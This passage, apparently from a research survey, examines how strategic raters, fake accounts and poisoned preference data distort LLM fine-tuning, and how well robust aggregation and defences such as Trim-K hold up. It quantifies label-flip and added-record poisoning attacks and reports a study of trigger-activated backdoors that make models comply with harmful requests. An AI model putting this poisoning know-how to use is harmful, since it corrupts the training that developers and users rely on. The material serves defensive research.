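The squared error encourages honesty because a rater who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being better expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. Hao and Duan prove that the gap between the system's total error and that of the best single rater grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. With a plain average or a median, the gap can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

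The proof that the rule rewards honesty assumes that raters want weight for its own sake. A rater who wants a particular model may willingly give up some weight to get it. Different assumptions about raters' goals also explain why Hao and Duan find that the median gives raters a reason to misreport, while Moulin proved the opposite. Moulin's raters want the result to be close to their ideal point, but Hao and Duan's want their own report to be chosen, so they try to guess where the middle will be.

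In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) apply the scheme to questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road is congested, which road sensors can confirm later. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to tell whether radio channels were busy, and their scheme did better than the median and several other weighting methods. They also prove that if the recorded truth is wrong with probability at most ε, a rater's best report is at most ε away from an honest one. This holds only if the errors in the recorded truth are independent of the reports, so it doesn't cover an attacker who corrupts the sensors or poses as a customer.

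In one of their simulations, with five raters and 500 rounds, α is about 0.05. At that rate, an attacker who is completely wrong on every question would lose half their weight relative to a perfect rater in about 13 rounds. A patient attacker could do better by starting out accurate. The most accurate rater in that simulation ended up with over 90% of the weight. An attacker in that position who then began to lie would keep a majority of the weight for about 40 more rounds, even if the other raters made no mistakes.

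An attacker could also lie on one question in 20 and answer the rest perfectly. The attacker's average squared error would be 0.05, the same as for an honest rater who is off by about 0.22 on every question, so both would get the same weight.

The scheme still offers protection against adversaries, because its error bound holds for any reports, honest or not. With five raters and 500 rounds, the system's average squared error is at most 0.12 above that of the one honest rater, even if the other four are adversaries. This protection comes from checking reports against the truth, and it would remain if no rater cared about weight. But the bound limits only the average error, and 0.12 allows complete errors on about one question in eight. Many preference questions, such as whether an answer is tactful, also have no later fact to check reports against.

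Hao and Duan extend the scheme to a system that can use only one rater per round, chosen at random in proportion to weight. This is a random dictatorship with changing odds. An attacker with 10% of the weight has a 10% chance of deciding all of a round's labels.

Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, use separate defences for self-interested and malicious participants. They study a planner who sets subsidies or other prices by polling members of a network, such as firms that do research. For firms that maximise their own payoff, the planner uses a charge related to VCG. Zhang and colleagues write that their strategyproof methods are not necessarily robust to malicious, or Byzantine, participants. For malicious firms, other members of the network act as auditors and compare the firm's answer with its public behaviour. The planner rejects the answer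 if the average mismatch is too large. This audit assumes that the auditors don't collude, and halving the error that can go undetected takes four times as many auditors.

### Attackers who report honestly

Suppose a company wants a tone of 8 and has taken over the account of the rater at 0. If it reports 8, the reports are 1, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and the median gives a tone of 6. Reporting 1,000 would also give 6, and reporting anything below 6 would give a colder tone, so the company gains nothing by misreporting its goal. Yet its honest report has still moved the tone from 5 to 6. If the developer used the highest report instead of the median, a company that wanted a tone of 50 could get it by reporting 50.

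This is true of any strategyproof rule without payments, as long as the attacker's goal fits the preferences the rule was designed for. The attacker doesn't need to know the other reports or work out a lie, so the developer can estimate the damage by assuming that attackers report their targets. But there may be no lie to detect, so the developer has to decide whether the company is entitled to rate at all, and can't use an aggregation rule to do so.

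Payments change the attacker's best report. Under VCG, an adversary who wants a tone of 20 gets only 6.4 by reporting 20. This adversary doesn't care about the charge, so it does better by reporting 88.

A saboteur may have no single ideal point to report, so its preferences may not be single-peaked. Suppose an adversary has taken over the account of the rater at 5 and wants the tone to be as far from 5 as possible in either direction. With the other reports at 0, 1, 6 and 10, the median can be anything from 1 to 6, and the adversary does best by reporting 0 to get a tone of 1. If the others had reported 0, 4, 9 and 10, it would do best by reporting 10 to get 9. The best report depends on what the others submit, so the adversary benefits from learning their reports first.

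The developer can't easily design a rule for raters who each have a least favourite point on the scale and like results better the further they are from it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* cites a proof that if all raters have such preferences, a strategyproof rule can only choose between the two ends of the scale.

### Collusion and fake accounts

Strategyproofness doesn't rule out collusion, and under VCG two raters can gain by lying together. If the raters at 6 and 10 agree to report 8 and 12, the tone rises from 4.4 to 5.2. The combined loss and charge falls from $3.20 to $2.60 for the rater at 6, and from $39.20 to $34.60 for the rater at 10. Each rater's exaggeration makes the other's look less harmful, so each is charged less than if they had exaggerated alone.

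Fake accounts are even more effective. The adversary who paid $1,156 for a tone of 20 could split the attack among several accounts:

| Accounts | Report from each | Total charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | $1,156 |
| 2 | 54 | $462.40 |
| 10 | 26.8 | $35.57 |
| 100 | 20.68 | $0.45 |

The total falls because VCG treats the other fake accounts as raters who also want a warm tone, so each account seems to do little harm. A self-interested rater can also gain by using fake accounts. With ten accounts that each report 12.8, the rater at 10 gets a tone of 10 for about $6, compared with a total cost of $39.20 for one honest report. Sun and colleagues' proposed charge deters a group from exaggerating its size, but their guarantee doesn't cover a group that registers as several groups.

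Moulin proved that the median on a line resists collusion, but it does not resist fake accounts. If the rater at 6 adds two accounts that also report 6, the median rises from 5 to 6. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (Todo, Okada and Yokoo, 2019) calls a rule false-name-proof if no rater can gain by adding fake votes. For a line, it gives the target rule as an example, a special case of Moulin's rules with all the fictitious votes at one point. The developer chooses a target in advance, and the rule adopts it whenever there are reports on both sides of it. If all the reports are on one side, the rule adopts the report closest to the target.

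With a target of 4, the five raters get a tone of 4, and adding 1,000 fake accounts at 6 would not change it. An adversary who adds accounts can only move the result toward the target, so the developer decides in advance where an attack could lead. The drawback is that the result doesn't depend on how many raters hold each view, so adding 1,000 real people who wanted 6 would not change it either.

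Rules like this are rare when there are several features. Todo and colleagues consider features with a few settings each, and raters who prefer results that are fewer steps from their ideal. They prove that with two features of three settings each, or with three yes-or-no features, no deterministic false-name-proof rule can both treat raters alike and always avoid results that could be improved for some raters without hurting others.

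Checking reports against the truth also helps against fake accounts. If an attacker adds 100 of them to the five raters in Hao and Duan's scheme, the fake accounts start with 95% of the weight. But over 500 rounds, the bound on the extra average error rises only from 0.12 to about 0.20, if one of the original raters is honest and accurate.

### What a cap on reports does

Few real platforms would accept a tone of 88 or 1,000. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and an adversary has taken over the account of the rater at 0. Under VCG, a report of 10 raises the tone from 4.4 to 6.4 and incurs a charge of $3.24. Only the limits of the scale contain the damage. The same report would still give 6.4 without the charge, and an adversary willing to pay could get any tone if the scale had no limits.

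How much the cap helps depends on the rule. In a large group, one report barely moves the mean. But if the developer adopts the highest report and all the honest ones are at or below 6, a single report of 10 moves the tone to 10, no matter how many raters there are. So under the same cap, adopting the highest report gives a lone adversary more power than taking the mean, even though the highest-report rule is the strategyproof one.

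A cap on what each account can report doesn't stop one person from using many accounts. If 1,000 honest raters average 4.4, an adversary with 100 fake accounts that all report 10 raises the mean to 4.9, and one with 1,000 raises it to 7.2. The developer therefore has to limit how many accounts one party can control as well as what each account can report.

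## What do poisoning-resistant training methods guarantee for preference data?

Once an attacker has corrupted the training data, limits on accounts and reports don't help, and the developer has to train without knowing which records are false. Researchers have calculated how many false records an attacker needs, and have designed training methods that limit the damage if the number of false records stays below a set threshold.

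### Flipped labels and added records

An attacker can flip labels, reversing the recorded winner of existing comparisons, or add new comparisons and choose both the answers and the labels. When answer A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons, 21 flips make B the winner. An attacker who only adds comparisons needs 41, because each one gives B a win without taking one from A.

Adding records may still be easier in practice than flipping labels. Anyone with fake accounts can add records, whereas flipping labels requires control over the stored data or the raters who supplied it. Added records can also cover prompts that no honest rater has seen.

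Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many added records are enough to make a trained model behave almost exactly as an attacker wants. They assume that the attacker knows the existing data and the training method, and that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features.

At the attacker's target, the existing comparisons pull the fitted weights back toward what honest raters reported, and the added ones have to cancel that pull. If the target model gives the winner of an added pair a reward that is x higher than the loser's, the pair contributes

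x / (1 + exp(x)).

A larger gap gives the pair more leverage, but the model then predicts its label better, and well-predicted records have little effect on the fit. The pair's contribution therefore never exceeds about 0.28. When the model gives single answers to prompts, each existing comparison pulls in the opposite direction by at most twice the overall size of the target's weights. If that size is 1, about seven added records per existing one are enough, plus a number that doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

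The number of records sufficient for an attack therefore grows in proportion to the original dataset, but the theorem doesn't show that an attacker always needs that many. If the existing data already leads to the target, the attacker needs none. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of records needed, but the formula subtracts the size of the existing dataset. With a large dataset, the bound is negative and therefore doesn't rule out any attack.

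### The fixed effect of a flip

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who can only flip labels. They assume a log-linear model, which describes each answer by a fixed list of features and learns one weight per feature. An answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum of its features. This is a considerable simplification, because real language models also learn the features.

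In such a model, a flip has the same effect at every point in training. Suppose DPO currently predicts a record's label with probability p. The record pulls the weights toward the recorded winner with strength 1 − p. After a flip, it pulls toward the other answer with strength p. The total change is (1 − p) + p = 1, whatever the model has learned so far. The flip therefore shifts the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, by a constant amount:

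shift = β × (features of the recorded winner − features of the loser).

Let g be the gradient that the honest data would produce at the attacker's target. The flips have to cancel g, apart from any error the attacker will tolerate. Each answer's feature list has a length of at most 1, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs

number of flips ≥ (‖g‖ − tolerance) / (2β).

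In the example with 100 comparisons, suppose the starting model is neutral, a single feature is 1 for answer A and −1 for answer B, and the attacker wants a tie. At a tie, each record pulls with strength β. The 70 wins for A and 30 for B leave a net pull of 40β, so the attacker needs at least 20 flips, and 20 are enough. With ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the attacker needs 200. The bound can be lower than the number of flips needed. If the features were ½ and −½, the bound would be 10, but the attacker would still need 20.

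Yang and colleagues also give certificates that no attack with K flips can reach a particular target. Flips work best when they all push the gradient in the same direction. Let S be the size of the largest shift from a single flip, and let μ measure how closely any two shifts line up, from 0 if they are all at right angles to 1 if some pair is parallel. An attack with K flips is impossible if

(‖g‖ − tolerance)² > S² × (K + μK(K − 1)).

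Suppose S is 1 and the flips have to cancel a pull of 10. The certificate rules out attacks with up to 99 flips if μ is 0, up to 27 if μ is 0.1 and up to 9 if μ is 1. Two nearly identical comparisons are enough to bring μ close to 1, so this certificate is probably weak for large datasets. A second certificate uses all the shifts together, so it is less sensitive to a single pair of duplicates. Both certificates cover one target at a time, and computing them requires the clean data.

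The experiments are small. In one, the researchers took 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a Reddit dataset, and chose a target policy they knew could be reached by flipping seven preference labels. The flips moved the trained policy 0.224 away from the clean one, measured by the total difference in probabilities, and to within 0.012 of the target.

### What attacks have done in experiments

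*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) reports larger tests of targeted flips. The researchers ran DPO on 6,000 comparisons each from SHP, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and the AI-labeled UltraFeedback-Binarized. They used Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models agree, to measure how far each attacked model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean labels.

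With 10% of the labels flipped, the divergence was 0.035 on SHP, 0.034 on HH-RLHF and 0.024 on UltraFeedback. With 30% flipped, it was 0.110, 0.120 and 0.071. For scale, if a clean model splits 50–50 between two answers, a poisoned model that splits 63–37 has a divergence of 0.035, and one that splits 73–27 has about 0.12. These models were log-linear and chose among existing answers, so the numbers don't measure how much poisoning would change a full language model's writing.

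An attacker may also poison several stages of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt and behave normally otherwise. They trained four open models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, and corrupted the fine-tuning examples, the preference data or both.

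Corrupting 2% of the fine-tuning examples that teach a model to refuse gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Later training on clean preference data cut this to almost zero. In the smallest model, an attacker who poisoned only the preference data had to corrupt 2% of the pairs to reach a 100% success rate under DPO. An attacker who had also corrupted 0.5% of the refusal examples reached nearly 100% by corrupting 1% of the pairs.

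Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model was harder to poison. Corrupting 5% of the preference pairs had no meaningful effect by itself, but it revived the backdoor in models whose fine-tuning data the attacker had also poisoned. A defence that leaves a few false labels in the preference data could therefore look adequate when preference training is tested alone but fail against an attacker who also poisons the fine-tuning data.

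These attacks needed far fewer than seven records for each existing record, probably because honest data contains almost no prompts with the trigger, so few records counteract the attack. To shift a model's general tone, an attacker would have to outweigh honest reports on the same question, so in that case the number of records needed should grow with the dataset.

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to RLHF with a reward model, the further the target is from the starting model. But in Sanderson and colleagues' tests, DPO was the easier of the two to poison. The theory compares bounds on the effort an attack takes in simplified models, so it may not predict which method is safer in practice.

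### Dropping the records that fit worst

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) designed RLHF methods with proven limits on the damage from corrupted preference data. Their attacker inspects the dataset, then changes the labels, the compared answers or both in up to a fraction ε of the records. They call this Huber's model, but it matches the strong contamination model described earlier, because the attacker sees the data before replacing part of it.

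The simplest version of their method has three steps:

1. Estimate how the features of compared answers normally differ, and filter out pairs that look abnormal.
2. Fit the reward to the share 1 − ε of the records that it can explain best. The algorithm fits the weights, sets aside the records that fit worst, and repeats until the fit stops improving.
3. Train the policy on this reward with a reinforcement learning method that itself tolerates corrupted data.

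The example with 100 comparisons illustrates the second step. Ten flips turn A's lead of 70 to 30 into 60 to 40, which cuts the reward difference from 0.85 to 0.41. A developer who sets ε at 10% drops the ten records that fit worst, all of them wins for B. This leaves 60 to 30 and a difference of 0.69, closer to the original 0.85. But if nobody has attacked the data, the same rule drops ten genuine wins for B and raises the difference from 0.85 to 1.25.

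Mandal and colleagues measure the loss in true reward compared with a target policy, such as the best one. How fast the limit on this loss shrinks depends on how well the data covers the features that matter:

| What the data covers | How the limit depends on ε | Reduction in ε that halves the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in which features can vary | Nearly proportional to ε | About 2-fold |
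| The target policy's behaviour, by a measure called the relative condition number | Proportional to ε^(1/4) when ε is small | 16-fold |
| The target policy's behaviour, by a measure called the generalised coverage ratio | Proportional to √ε | 4-fold |

Preference data for a language model can hardly cover every direction, so the weaker conditions are more relevant. Under the last condition, the limit for single answers is a multiple of d^(3/2)√ε, where d is the number of features and ε is the fraction of data corrupted. With 100 features and 1% corruption, this expression equals 100, but rewards in the model can differ by at most 20. If the multiplier is 1, the limit is informative only when corruption is below 0.04%.

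The method for the middle row is also far too slow to use at this scale. It calls another reinforcement learning algorithm roughly d⁵/ε³ times, or 10¹⁶ times with the same numbers. The theorems show that some protection is possible in principle, but a developer couldn't rely on these limits for a real language model.

### Dropping the pairs where a flip matters most

Trim-K Robust-DPO, the main defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, builds on Yang and colleagues' finding that a flip has a fixed effect. The developer can calculate before training how much a flip would change the gradient for each pair:

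impact score = β × distance between the two answers' features.

The developer chooses K, an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, and removes the K pairs with the highest scores, without trying to identify which labels are false. The developer then runs ordinary DPO on the rest. The scores depend on a distance that stays the same when the winner and loser are swapped, so an attacker who flips labels can't affect which pairs the developer removes.

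*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* splits the remaining error into two parts. Trimming bias is the error from discarding K pairs, which would occur even if every label were clean. The surviving attack is the effect of flipped labels among the pairs that remain. Let N be the number of pairs, T the sum of the removed scores and δ the highest score that remains. Compared with DPO on the full clean dataset, the gradient is off by at most

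(Kδ + T)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term limits the bias from trimming, and the second limits the part of the attack that survives it. Together they imply a limit on the final weights and the policy, provided that training stays within a bounded region and the remaining pairs cover every direction in which the weights move.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, K is 100, the removed pairs each score 1.5, and the highest remaining score is 0.5. The trimming bias is then at most 0.2 and the surviving attack at most 0.056, for a total of 0.256. Without any defence, 100 flips could shift the gradient by at most T/N, or 0.15. The bound for Trim-K is always larger than the bound without a defence, because its formula adds other terms to T/N.

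The computable guarantee on the gradient is therefore never better than the one for undefended DPO. Trim-K can still do better in practice if the discarded pairs would have taught the model much the same thing as the remaining pairs, but a developer can't check this without clean labels. The paper notes that its bounds don't rank the methods.

The main experiment used 160,000 SHP comparisons and flipped 30% of the labels, which the researchers call a severe stress test. The table gives the divergence from DPO on clean labels, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt, so lower is better. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting weights.

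| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Loss designed for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it removes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from discarding data. Trim-K had the same divergence on clean data when the developer wrongly expected 48,000 flips. The zero in the table assumes that the developer knows there is no attack and removes nothing.

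Trim-K did worse against targeted flips than no defence did. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and also discarded almost 28,000 honest labels, so the share of false labels in the remaining data fell only from 30% to about 25%. A softer version, which gives high-impact pairs less weight instead of deleting them, did slightly better but still worse than ordinary DPO.

The smaller runs on three datasets, all with targeted flips, gave similar results:

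| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 10% | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 10% | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

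At 30%, nearly all the improvement comes from the penalty rather than trimming. At 10%, seven of the nine defended results are worse than ordinary DPO, and the other two, both on SHP, are better by only 0.001. Another test used Trim-K without the penalty. The researchers flipped 20% of the labels and used a clean model to pick the best K. In eight of nine runs, the best choice was to remove nothing.

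### Random mistakes are a different problem

A defence can perform poorly when it assumes the wrong kind of error, as the last row of the SHP table shows. The loss designed for random flips assumes that every label has the same independent chance of being wrong. It was the best of these methods when that assumption held, but by far the worst against targeted flips.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, allow the chance of a mistake to vary from pair to pair. In their model, a rater first forms an honest judgement, and then a distraction or some other outside cause may reverse it. If the honest judgement favours the recorded winner with probability p, and the chance of a reversal is e, the probability of the recorded label is

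(1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

The method estimates e from the length of the answers, how predictable their text is and how strongly the model prefers one to the other. This makes sense for tired raters, who may make more mistakes on long answers. A targeted attacker chooses which labels to flip based on their combined effect on the model, so the flips need not follow any such pattern. Other robust versions of DPO, including several that Jian and Yang (2026) compare in *TPO*, are designed to handle noisy labels or a change in prompts or users after training, not an attacker.

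Self-interested raters don't fit the model of random mistakes either. A rater who always pretends to dislike headings produces consistent labels, and any single record looks the same as one from someone who really dislikes headings.

### What counts as a clean label

Trim-K's benchmark is DPO trained on the labels from before the attack. Mandal and colleagues instead judge a policy by the reward that they assume generated the uncorrupted labels. Both treat labels the attacker didn't change as honest, apart from chance variation in raters' choices. If self-interested raters lied in their original reports, those lies are part of the "clean" data, and even a perfect defence against the attacker would reproduce their effect.

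The Trim-K paper doesn't analyse self-interested raters, but they could still gain under its method. The developer removes pairs regardless of their labels, then fits one model to the pooled labels on the remaining pairs, as in ordinary DPO. A rater can steer that fit by lying.

The earlier example with three raters and four answers shows this. There are 18 reports, three for each pair. Suppose C and D differ most in their features, the model can give each answer any reward, and the developer sets K at 3. Trim-K then removes the three reports that compare C with D. The third rater, who prefers B to A, can still lie when comparing A with C and A with D. As before, A drops from eight wins to six, B keeps its seven, and the model learns to favour B.

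Trimming can reduce the effect of a lie by chance. If A and D had been the most different pair, Trim-K would have removed one of the two false reports, leaving A and B tied. But a rater who can estimate which pairs the developer will remove can lie only about the others.

Trim-K limits what one rater can gain by lying. If a rater supplies m of the remaining labels, lying can shift the gradient by at most mδ/(N − K). For a rater who supplied 100 of the 112,000 labels that remained in the SHP experiment, this limit would be less than a thousandth of δ. Undefended DPO has a similar limit, with the highest score in the full dataset in place of δ and N in place of N − K. As with the trimmed mean of numbers, limiting a rater's influence reduces the gain from each lie but does not make honesty the best choice.

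Mandal and colleagues' method does use labels to decide which records to drop, but this can increase a rater's influence. Suppose A beats B in 52 of 100 comparisons, and the developer drops the 10% of records that fit worst. All ten are wins for B, which leaves 52 to 38 and a reward difference of 0.31 in A's favour. If four of the labels for A had gone to B instead, the developer would have dropped ten wins for A, and the difference would have been 0.31 in B's favour. If the developer dropped no records, the same four labels would have moved the difference only from 0.08 in A's favour to 0.08 in B's. Dropping the worst-fitting records therefore makes a few labels count about four times as much when opinion is this closely divided.

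A method that drops the records that fit worst can also remove the views of an honest minority, just as discarding outliers can. It would probably keep the records of a self-interested rater who exaggerates a popular view, because those records would fit well.

A related paper by Nika, Mandal and colleagues, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does include self-interest, but only in how the trained agents act. Each record lists the preferences of several agents, and an attacker may corrupt a share ε of the records. The method searches for an equilibrium among the agents. The most an agent could then gain by changing its own behaviour is nearly proportional to ε with full coverage, and proportional to √ε with weaker coverage. These limits don't cover what an agent could gain by misreporting its preferences before training.

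A developer could try to cover strategic raters by counting every lie as a flipped label and raising K to match. Trim-K's guarantee would then apply to the model that honest reports would have produced. But if 300 of 1,000 raters each lie on half their labels, K has to be at least 15% of the dataset, even without an adversary. If most raters lie, the developer faces the honest-majority problem again. K would have to be at least the total number of lies, and the developer has no clean labels to count them with.

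## Can one system withstand both kinds of rater?

Adversaries can corrupt more labels than their own by giving other raters a reason to lie. Suppose a platform pays a rater $1 whenever their label matches that of another randomly chosen rater. A rater thinks answer A is better than answer B and expects 80% of honest raters to agree. If everyone is honest, reporting A earns 80 cents on average and reporting B earns 20. But if the rater believes that 40% of the others are adversaries who always report B, then reporting A earns 48 cents and reporting B earns 52, so this rater lies too. Even if there are no adversaries, most of the labels can be false if enough raters believe there are.

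*Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) points out that adversaries do harm both through their own reports and through the reports of people who respond to them. A strategyproof rule prevents the harm from people's responses, because honesty remains a rater's best choice whatever anyone else submits. When raters have single-peaked preferences on a line, the median also limits the harm from adversaries' own reports, as long as adversaries control fewer than half of all reports. Handling both kinds of rater is hardest where no good strategyproof rule exists and the designer has to rely on raters being honest because they expect others to be.

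### When up to k players may do anything

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, studies games in which up to k of the n players are "faulty". A faulty player may be confused or malicious. The others know the limit k, but not who is faulty, how many there are or what they will do. In a fault-tolerant equilibrium, each player's action is at least as good for them as any other, whatever the faulty players do, as long as the remaining players keep to their own equilibrium actions. Let a* be the equilibrium actions, b any other action that player i could take, and M any group of at most k other players. The condition is

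Uᵢ(a*ᵢ, a* of the rest, anything by M) ≥ Uᵢ(b, a* of the rest, anything by M).

This is an ordinary equilibrium when k = 0. When k = n − 1, it is as demanding as strategyproofness, because all the other players may do anything.

Good incentives alone are not enough. In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is the best choice whatever the others do, but a single faulty bidder can still win the item by bidding more than it is worth to anyone. Eliaz therefore also requires that the outcome still be one the designer wants when up to k players deviate.

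Eliaz proves that a designer can meet both requirements if there are at least three players, k is less than n/2 − 1, and the designer's rule for choosing outcomes has two properties:

- If at least n − 1 players have the same favourite, the rule allows that outcome.
- Suppose a change in preferences makes the rule abandon an outcome. Then there is some alternative that at least k + 1 players liked no better than that outcome before the change, and at least one of them now prefers the alternative.

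The limit on k allows one faulty player among five, four among 11 and 499 among 1,001. A dictatorship cannot tolerate even one faulty player, since that player might be the dictator.

The median of the five tones has both properties with k = 1. In Eliaz's general procedure, each rater announces all five ideal points, a tone and a whole number. Three rules then decide the result:

1. If at least four raters announce the same ideal points and the tone that is their median, the developer adopts that tone.
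2. If exactly three do, their tone still wins unless the other two jointly ask for another one. The two get their wish only if, according to the ideal points that the three announced, neither of them would like the new tone better.
3. Otherwise, the rater with the highest number chooses the tone.

If the honest raters all announce the true ideal points, the tone is 5, and one adversary can't change it. Under the ordinary median, the same adversary could move it to 1 or 6. Two dissenters can get only a tone that neither prefers. If everyone instead coordinates on false ideal points that lead to the wrong tone, some rater could gain by joining a faulty rater in asking for a different tone, so the false announcement is not a fault-tolerant equilibrium. The third rule keeps wider disagreements from settling, because a rater who dislikes the result can name a higher number.

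The procedure works well because the raters know one another's ideal points, so four of them can report the fifth's. Strangers who compare chatbot answers lack this knowledge. Eliaz also notes that a procedure built for a limit of k faulty players may fail when the limit is k − 1, and that players who expect no faults may settle into other equilibria with bad outcomes.

Some players look faulty because they want something the system doesn't offer. Eliaz's example is an Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon, in which Arab citizens preferred Barak but didn't vote, to punish him. A rater who marks every answer as bad to protest low pay would be a similar case.

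### When honesty takes effort

The fault-tolerant equilibrium leaves out the utility that participants lose by taking part. In *Regret Freedom Isn't Free*, Wong, Levy and colleagues (2011) study networks whose participants benefit from exchanging messages but lose a little utility for each one they send. They prove that no equilibrium in which anyone communicates can be a best response to every possible fault, because the first message a participant sends might go to a recipient that has already crashed, and the sender would then have done better not to send it. They add that the result also applies to Eliaz's kind of equilibrium.

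Knowing more about the faults hardly helps. If participants know which of them are faulty but not how those will behave, the only possible equilibria exclude the faulty ones completely. If they know that faulty participants crash at the start but not who they are, no equilibrium with communication exists.

The theorem is about the messages raters send, but careful rating also takes effort. A rater may spend ten minutes comparing two long answers when adversaries have already determined the result, in which case guessing would have been better. A developer probably can't make honest rating the best choice in every such case without removing the burden of that effort.

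Wong and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker standard, in which participants respond as well as they can to the faults they expect. They may prepare for the worst case or assign probabilities to different faults. In one worst-case example, participants send messages to each other in every round, but stop sending to anyone who fails to reciprocate, and stop altogether after too many failures. Suppose up to two of ten participants are faulty, the others don't collude, and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. If a participant needs messages from seven others to benefit, cooperating is an equilibrium when the benefit is at least 31 times the cost of a message. But the guarantee depends on what participants expect, which a developer can't easily observe.

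### Paying for informative labels

Peer prediction pays raters by comparing their reports with other people's when nobody can check the truth. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) explain in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that the original method made honesty an equilibrium but often left dishonest equilibria that paid more. Under the $1 payment for matching labels, for example, raters who all report "the first answer is better" every time earn the full dollar without reading anything.

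Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang apply peer prediction to a mixed crowd. A share α of the raters are adversaries who see their own honest judgements, collude and report anything. (This α has nothing to do with α-strategyproofness.) All the others want to maximise their expected payment. The mechanism pays them for mutual information, which measures how much one rater's labels reveal about another's. If P(x, y) is the probability that the first rater reports x and the second reports y, then

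mutual information = ½ × the sum over all x and y of |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|.

This is zero when the labels are unrelated. Suppose each answer in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, and two honest raters agree 80% of the time. The table shows what happens when the second rater stays honest and the first tries different strategies.

| What the first rater does | Agreement with the honest rater | Mutual information |
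|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 80% | 0.30 |
| Reverses a random 20% of labels | 68% | 0.18 |
| Always reports "first answer" | 50% | 0 |
| Reverses every label | 20% | 0.30 |

Honesty is rewarded because of the data-processing inequality. If a rater changes their labels without any extra information about the other rater's, the mutual information between the two sets of labels can't rise. Always giving the same label reduces it to zero, and random changes lower it.

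Reversing every label destroys no information, because anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it, so the payment is the same as for honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the designer doesn't know in advance how the judgements are distributed, a large class of mechanisms can never pay strictly more for honesty than for certain schemes in which raters agree to swap the labels' meanings. For preference data, a complete reversal would be disastrous. A rater who cares only about money has no reason to choose it, but a rater with even a slight wish to reverse the model's preferences could do so without losing any pay.

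### The guarantee for a mixed crowd

The main theorem reduces the design of payments to a problem in robust statistics, which is to estimate mutual information accurately even though some labels come from adversaries. Let I be the mutual information between a rater's honest labels and those of an honest peer. Suppose that, whatever the adversaries do, a rater's expected payment is at least I − ε₁ when all the self-interested raters are honest, and at most I + ε₂ under any strategies. Then, if all the self-interested raters are honest, no change of strategy by one or more of them can raise a rater's expected payment by more than ε₁ + ε₂. If I is larger than ε₁ + ε₂, they also expect to earn strictly more than they would by submitting labels unrelated to the answers.

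The obvious estimate compares each rater with one random peer. Schoenebeck and colleagues show that the margin is then about 4α, where α is the fraction of adversarial raters, plus a term that shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Ignoring that term, the margin is 0.2 with 5% adversaries and 0.4 with 10%. An honest rater earns only 0.30 in the example, so the guarantee has no value at 10%.

A better estimate uses the fact that each adversary controls only their own labels. All the raters label all the tasks, and the mechanism computes each rater's pay in three steps:

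1. Divide the tasks among the other raters, so that each of them supplies one batch of paired labels. With 101 raters and 10,000 tasks, there are 100 batches of 100 pairs.
2. Use a robust learning algorithm to estimate how honest pairs are distributed. Only about a share α of the batches can be corrupt.
3. Compute the mutual information from this estimate and pay the rater accordingly.

Qiao and Valiant's algorithm has an error proportional to α/√K, where K is the number of pairs in a batch. If there are enough raters, quadrupling the batch size halves the error. The margin shrinks to zero as the numbers of raters and tasks grow, so in the limit the adversaries have no effect on the incentive to be honest.

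Qiao and Valiant's guarantee holds only if α is at most 1/900, so a crowd of a million could include at most about 1,100 adversaries. The number of raters required also grows with 1/α², which is at least 810,000, and this is multiplied by an unstated constant. The mechanism can handle the same share of adversaries as the learning algorithm, so an algorithm that tolerated a larger share would raise the limit on α and reduce the number of raters required.

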